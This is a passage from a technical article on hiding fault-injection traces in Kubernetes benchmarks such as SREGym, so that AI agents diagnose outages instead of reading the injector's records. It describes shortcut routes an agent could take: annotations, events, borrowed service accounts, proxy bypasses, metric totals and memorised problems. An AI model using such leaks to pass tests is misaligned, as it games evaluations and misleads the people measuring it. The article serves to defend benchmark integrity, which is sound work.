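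Events are a more serious gap, because RBAC can't let an agent read events about failed health checks while blocking those from Chaos Mesh. It also can't hide part of an object, so an agent allowed to read the payment pod can read all of its annotations, including the one where Chaos Mesh saves the correct image during a pod-failure experiment.

An agent that has to repair the shop may need permission to create pods, which also lets it run a pod under any service account (the identity Kubernetes gives to a program) in the same namespace. If the injector's service account is in the shop's namespace, the agent can use its permissions. A privileged pod, which has broad access to the machine, could also reveal netem rules and the command line of stress-ng. The injector's account should therefore be in a separate namespace where the agent can't create anything, and the cluster should reject privileged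 pods from the agent. Rejecting them makes the setup somewhat less realistic, since engineers do use privileged pods to investigate faults on a node.

### The filtering proxy

SREGym lets agents run arbitrary kubectl commands and gives developers who build their own tools direct access to the Kubernetes API. Permission rules alone can't hide much from agents with such broad access. Clark and colleagues say that SREGym hides its fault-injection components behind a proxy that agents can't see. They don't specify which objects the proxy filters, how it recognises them, or whether it covers the direct API connection.

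The project's README describes a different barrier. Agents always run in isolated Docker containers, which keeps them away from the problem definitions and the grading code. This is necessary because an SREGym problem's name can reveal most of the answer, as `missing_env_variable_astronomy_shop` does. But the container doesn't change what the cluster returns to a kubectl command. An outsider would have to read the proxy's code or search a running cluster for leaks to find out how thoroughly SREGym hides the injector and its traces.

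In general, a filtering proxy sits between the agent and the Kubernetes API server. The agent's credentials work only at the proxy, which forwards each request under its own account and edits the reply before passing it on. To hide Chaos Mesh in the shop, it would have to do at least the following:

- drop the tool's pods, namespace and custom resources from every list, and remove the custom types from the list of types;
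- answer a direct request for a hidden object with the same "not found" error that a nonexistent object produces;
- drop events that the tool wrote, while keeping those from Kubernetes;
- remove the tool's annotations and its entries in the managed fields from objects the agent may see;
- refuse to show logs from hidden pods or run commands in them.

This closes the gaps in RBAC that involve events and annotations, but it takes more work to maintain because a new version of the chaos tool may add an object type that the proxy doesn't recognize. Hidden objects can also cause strange errors. If the agent tries to create a namespace with the same name as a hidden one, the API server will return an "already exists" error. An agent that can run commands inside a pod may also be able to contact the API server from there, bypassing the proxy. Network rules can block that route, but some legitimate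 applications need it.

The proxy must not hide the fault itself. If it hides a bad network policy because the injector created it, the agent sees a broken front page with no visible cause. The proxy's rules should therefore hide records of the injection but leave the damage visible.

### Why logs, metrics and events need the same filter

A filter on the Kubernetes API covers only what the agent reads through that API. SREGym also gives agents metrics from Prometheus, container logs from Loki and request traces from Jaeger. These programs answer queries from their own copies of the data, so the cluster's permission rules don't apply to what they return.

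Metrics can reveal an injector that is hidden from an agent's kubectl. Sysdig's *Kubernetes kube-proxy* contains a typical configuration for collecting metrics from kube-proxy, a standard Kubernetes networking component unrelated to SREGym's proxy. One of its rules stores the pod's name with each metric, and another copies every label on the pod. A collector that applied the same rules to all pods would also store the injector's name and labels, which the agent could then find with one Prometheus query.

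Filtering the answers to such queries is difficult because many of them are totals. Suppose the shop has 40 pods and the injector has another four, one controller and a daemon on each of three nodes. The proxy lists 40 pods, but a query that counts pods in Prometheus returns 44. The agent then knows that something is hidden, even if the filter has removed every name. It is safer not to collect the data at all. In Prometheus, a builder can exclude the injector's namespace with a rule like this:

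```yaml
- source_labels: [__meta_kubernetes_namespace]
  regex: chaos-mesh
  action: drop
```

The rule stops Prometheus from collecting metrics directly from the injector's pods. It doesn't affect programs that report on the whole cluster from a single address, so the builder has to filter their output separately. The log collector and any tool that copies events into the log store need similar exclusions. The node's total CPU use will still include the injector's share, but that is hard to notice on a busy machine.

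Filtering only the benchmark's own tools isn't enough either. Claude Code and Codex independently found the addresses of SREGym's monitoring programs and queried them with curl, a general program for sending web requests. These queries made up only 2–3% of their tool calls. Clark and colleagues present this as ordinary behaviour by coding agents, and nothing suggests that the agents were trying to avoid a filter. But an agent that queries the data store directly would bypass a filter built into the provided tool, so the injector's traces have to be removed from the data itself.

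### Cleaning up before the agent starts

The builder can avoid leaving an edit history by deploying the faulty version from the start. If the installation files already contain the wrong address for the quote service, the shipping deployment has only one ReplicaSet, its last-applied annotation matches its live settings, and Helm's saved configuration contains the same wrong address.

Erasing the history after an edit is less reliable. A builder can delete the old ReplicaSet of the `shipping` deployment, but the deployment still records that it is at revision 2. Its `generation` field also goes up each time somebody changes its specification. In a fresh cluster where every other deployment is at 1, an agent can identify the faulty deployment because it is the only one at 2.

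If the first deployment is faulty, the shop has never worked. Its metrics contain no healthy period, so an agent can't compare response times from before and after the failure, as engineers do in most investigations. Such a failure is plausible for a new application, but a shop that has served customers for years usually fails after a change. A faulty first deployment also rules out failures that develop in stages. One of SREGym's metastable failures needs a timeout of 50 milliseconds with 30 retries, a load of 3,000 requests per second and a short burst of processor stress. The builder could deploy the timeout and retry settings from the start, but the stress has to come later, when the system is already under heavy load.

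The builder can keep a healthy baseline by running the correct version first and making the faulty edit one of many, but this leaves a record of the edit. Including the fault in the first deployment seems better for testing whether an agent can trace failed requests, while the change history is part of the task when testing whether it can handle a bad release.

Giving the injector neutral names takes comparatively little work. The standard installation command on the Chaos Mesh home page names both the installation and its namespace "chaos-mesh", and a builder can change both to something like "platform-tools". But the object types still belong to the group `chaos-mesh.org`, and the images keep their original names unless the builder copies them to a private registry. Renaming therefore helps mainly with names that other programs copy, such as the namespace label on metrics.

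The builder can remove injector events by the type of object they concern:

`kubectl delete events -n shop --field-selector involvedObject.kind=NetworkChaos`

`involvedObject` is the older name for the `regarding` field. The events have to be deleted after the injection and before the agent starts, and the tool may write more later. They should be deleted by object type or author, not by target. If a builder deletes every event that mentions payment, 39 services still have normal start-up events and one has none, which is as informative as the original message.

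Timing also reveals information. If the agent always starts four minutes after the injection, it can learn to look for whatever changed four minutes before it started. A variable wait makes this harder, but only if other things in the cluster change too. Otherwise the faulty edit is the only change in the window, however long the window is. If unrelated changes occur every five minutes on average, a two-minute window for the injection time contains 0.4 of them on average. If the wait varies between 5 and 50 minutes, the window is 45 minutes long and contains about nine.

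The average wait in this example is 27.5 minutes instead of four, which adds 23.5 hours of cluster time to a test of 60 tasks. It would add about 22,700 hours to one training pass over all of SREGym's fault and target combinations, which takes roughly 58,000 attempts. Testers can reduce this time by letting the application run and the unrelated changes accumulate in advance, saving the state of the cluster, and starting many tasks from copies of it.

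### Adding unrelated changes and disturbances

SREGym's use of noise is the best-documented attempt to make a test cluster less tidy. When noise is on, the framework picks two disturbances at random every five minutes, such as a pod restart or a network delay, and runs each for two minutes. The table shows the success rates that Clark and colleagues report, first without noise and then with it.

| Agent and model | Diagnosis | Mitigation | Both in the same run |
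|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |

Claude Code's ten-point drop means it made 169 correct diagnoses in 270 runs instead of 196. Transcripts suggest that diagnosis suffered because agents often mistook a disturbance for the target failure. In several cases they found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 also often ran out of time under noise, which may explain much of its unusually large drop in mitigation.

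The effect varies. On the 13 problems with new types of failure, Claude Code's diagnosis rate rose with noise, from 38.5% to 51.3%. That is five more correct diagnoses in 39 runs. The increase may be due to chance, which is a reason to be cautious about the smaller differences in the table.

These results measure how much noise distracts an agent, but they don't show whether noise would stop it from using a visible injector, because SREGym hides its injectors in both conditions. Testing that would take a second pair of runs, with and without noise, in which the agent can see the injector.

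Noise could offer some protection if it left the same kinds of artifact as the fault. With four similar NetworkChaos objects in the shop, one real and three harmless, an agent that copied its diagnosis from one at random would be right a quarter of the time. But SREGym's disturbances end after two minutes while the fault persists, so an agent that could see the objects could identify the real one by checking which was still there a few minutes later.

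An agent could find the fault by comparing configurations, so the builder has to edit healthy services too. An earlier list of SREGym's noise injectors, in a demonstration paper by Clark and colleagues, comes closer to this than the current list. It includes resources left behind by old work, scheduled maintenance, and noise in the logs and metrics. A builder could go further and raise one service's memory limit, release a harmless new version of another, and change the number of copies of a third. If nine healthy services have a recent edit as well as the faulty one, picking a recently edited service at random finds the fault 10% of the time instead of always.

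The unrelated edits need to resemble the faulty one. If faults always change environment variables and the harmless edits only change labels, an agent can learn to ignore labels. The harmless edits should instead change the same kinds of settings to other values that work. If one of those values turns out not to work, it adds a second cause that is missing from the ground truth, so the builder should first run the harmless edits without the fault and confirm that no alert fires.

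Adding noise does not always make an environment more realistic. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their noise omits several production conditions, including erratic traffic, partial network partitions and slow exhaustion of resources. An agent may cope with random pod restarts every five minutes and still be confused by a gradual memory leak.

### Varying the fault and the target

A benchmark with fixed problems can leak through public code. The port problem in AIOpsLab breaks "user-service" in a social network application, and SREGym, which includes AIOpsLab's problems, uses the same service in its code example. A model that saw either repository during training might blame that service's port without investigating. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but 34 of SREGym's 90 problems come directly from AIOpsLab or ITBench, so it could affect more than a third of the benchmark.

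Drawing new combinations of fault and target makes a memorised answer useless. The 90 published problems use only about 2.5% of the 3,623 viable pairs that Clark and colleagues count in SREGym. The pairs are less varied than their number suggests, because nearly all of them apply one of 25 Kubernetes-level faults to one of 139 pods, and only nine involve the node or the kernel. An agent trained on random pairs would see one of those nine about once in 400 tasks. A trainer who wants it to learn about hardware should therefore choose the type of fault first and then the target.

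The pairs also need checking. Clark and colleagues have tested only their curated problems from end to end, and some of the others may produce no visible failure, for example because customers rarely use the broken service. *Cloud-OpsBench* generates and checks its cases systematically. It describes each type of fault as a template with blanks. In one template, a service's selector must not match the labels of the pods behind it, and the service and labels are left blank. A program fills in the blanks, injects the fault, and keeps the case only if the expected failure appears. This produced 754 cases from 57 types of fault.

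Varying the fault's target doesn't help if the agent can read the injector's records. A NetworkChaos object identifies the correct target whether it is payment or any of the other 39 services. In training, variation could even strengthen the agent's habit of looking for these records, because if it can't memorise answers, reading them may be the only shortcut that works on every task. Builders should therefore hide the injector before varying the targets.

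Varying how the injector makes the same change also helps. A wrong port can come from a direct edit, a Helm upgrade or a faulty first deployment. An agent that traces failed requests should do about equally well on all three, while one that looks for old ReplicaSets will fail when there are none.

### Searching for leaks before each run

Even a careful builder will miss something, so the last step before a run is to search everything the agent can read. The search has to use the agent's own credentials and network access, because an administrator sees a different cluster. A basic version for Kubernetes objects fits in a few lines:

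```
for t in $(kubectl api-resources --verbs=list -o name); do
  echo "$t"
  kubectl get "$t" -A -o yaml --show-managed-fields
done | grep -inE 'chaos|litmus|netem|stress-ng|inject'
```

The search goes through every object type, prints the type's name and all readable objects, and checks the text for words that suggest an injector. The agent may have permission to read objects in a single namespace but not in the whole cluster, so the builder should repeat the search for each namespace. The builder should also run similar searches on pod logs, the log store, the names and labels in the metric store, and the commands the agent can run inside pods.

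Choosing the search terms takes some trial and error. Searching for "fault" also finds every "default" in the cluster, and "inject" matches legitimate software that adds helper containers to pods. The builder has to decide whether each match is a leak, and can record the harmless ones so that they don't raise an alarm next time. The list should also include terms from the task itself, such as the experiment's name and the exact size of the delay.

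A word search can't find an artifact that contains no suspicious word. The second ReplicaSet in a fresh cluster looks like any other ReplicaSet and is a clue only because no other service has a second one. The builder can find such clues by saving the same information from a healthy copy of the shop and comparing the two. Once the comparison ignores random names and timestamps, every difference should be either the fault itself or one of its natural effects. For the delay at payment, the Kubernetes objects should be nearly identical, so a new annotation or a higher `generation` would stand out. This is close to an automated version of the counterfactual test, but it doubles the set-up work and uses a healthy shop for comparison rather than one with the same fault from natural causes.

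Even if a search before the run finds no traces of the injector, the chaos tool in a live cluster may write a new event or start a helper pod while the agent is working. A second search after the run would catch any traces that remain, and the tester could then discard the run.

### Live systems or snapshots

Snapshots make this kind of inspection much easier. Because *Cloud-OpsBench* captures its tool responses in advance, a script can search all of them once and a person can review the matches. Every agent then gets the same cleaned responses. The agent can reach the stored files only through the tools that replay them, so it can't borrow a service account or list processes on a node.

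The inspection matters because each case contains events, logs and metrics from before the fault, when the system was confirmed healthy, until the failure was confirmed. The injection happens during that period, so the stored data includes any records the injector left unless someone removes them. Any leak that remains after the inspection is available to every agent that runs the case.

*Cloud-OpsBench* justifies snapshots mainly as a way to compare agents fairly. The same fault can be mild in one live run and severe in the next, depending on workload, free capacity and where Kubernetes places the pods. Part of the difference between two agents' scores may therefore come from the system rather than the agents. Each live run also needs a clean cluster, a warm-up, an injection, a check and a reset.

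Clark and colleagues object that this variation is part of the job. In production, signals are incomplete and the system changes while the engineer works. An engineer issues a command, waits for it to take effect, watches what happens and decides what to do next. They argue that a snapshot reduces this work to sorting through logs.

Agents in Cloud-OpsBench do choose which tool to call and which component to examine, and they adjust their next step to what they find, so that description is a little unfair. But they can't act on the system. In SREGym, direct network tests and commands that change the cluster together made up about 8–16% of tool calls, depending on the agent and on whether there was noise. Some of those calls belong to mitigation, which a snapshot can't test. The rest may be disproportionately important, because sending one test request to the payment service can settle a question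 that an hour of reading logs doesn't.

Snapshots are better for preventing leaks, since a finite set of responses is easier to clean than a live cluster in which the agent can run almost anything. But testing whether an agent can safely operate a system requires a live cluster. Clark and colleagues note that SREGym can also generate static datasets, so a builder could use one injected fault to create both a cleaned snapshot for training and comparing diagnoses and a live task for testing repairs.

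### When cleaning goes too far

Engineers diagnose real failures using events, revision histories and timestamps, but these records also reveal which failures were injected. If a builder deletes all of them, the agent has less evidence than an engineer would, and a low score may reflect the missing evidence more than the agent's ability.

The image problem in *sregym rfc2* shows how this could happen. An agent has to find out that the pod can't download its image because it lacks credentials. Kubernetes reports such failures in events, so a cleaning script that deletes every event would remove the explanation. The failure would then in effect go unreported, which Kubernetes' developers had treated as a bug.

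Training on over-cleaned systems could also teach an agent bad habits. An agent that has never seen a useful revision history has no reason to check one, although doing so may be the fastest way to find the cause of a real outage. It might also learn to recognise a test, because few production clusters have no old events or previous revisions.

To avoid removing too much, a builder can list the evidence that a natural version of the fault would leave and check before each run that all of it is still there. For a wrong port, the list might include refused connections in the logs, failed requests in the traces and the port number in the service's settings. The builder can also ask an experienced engineer to diagnose a few cleaned tasks with the agent's tools. If the engineer can't solve them, the builder has probably removed too much evidence.

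### Remaining gaps

The table lists the main artifacts, the defence that suits each, and what an agent may still be able to use.

| Artifact | Defence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos object and its status | Plant a real defect, or hide the object with permissions or a proxy | The list of object types; error messages |
| Injector's pods | Inject from outside the cluster, or filter the API, logs and metrics | Pod totals; direct connections to the data stores |
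| Injector's events | Filter or delete by author or object type | Copies in the log store; events written later |
| Netem rules and kernel modules | Block privileged pods and access to the node | The unnaturally steady form of the delay |
| Telltale names | Neutral names and realistic faulty values | Object types and image names |
| Old ReplicaSets and saved settings | Deploy the faulty version from the start | Original files online; no healthy baseline |
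| A single recent change | Unrelated edits and a variable start time | Harmless edits that look different from faults |
| Memorised problems | New combinations of fault and target | Artifacts that appear in the same place every time |
| Traces nobody thought of | Word search and comparison with a healthy copy | Traces that appear during the run |
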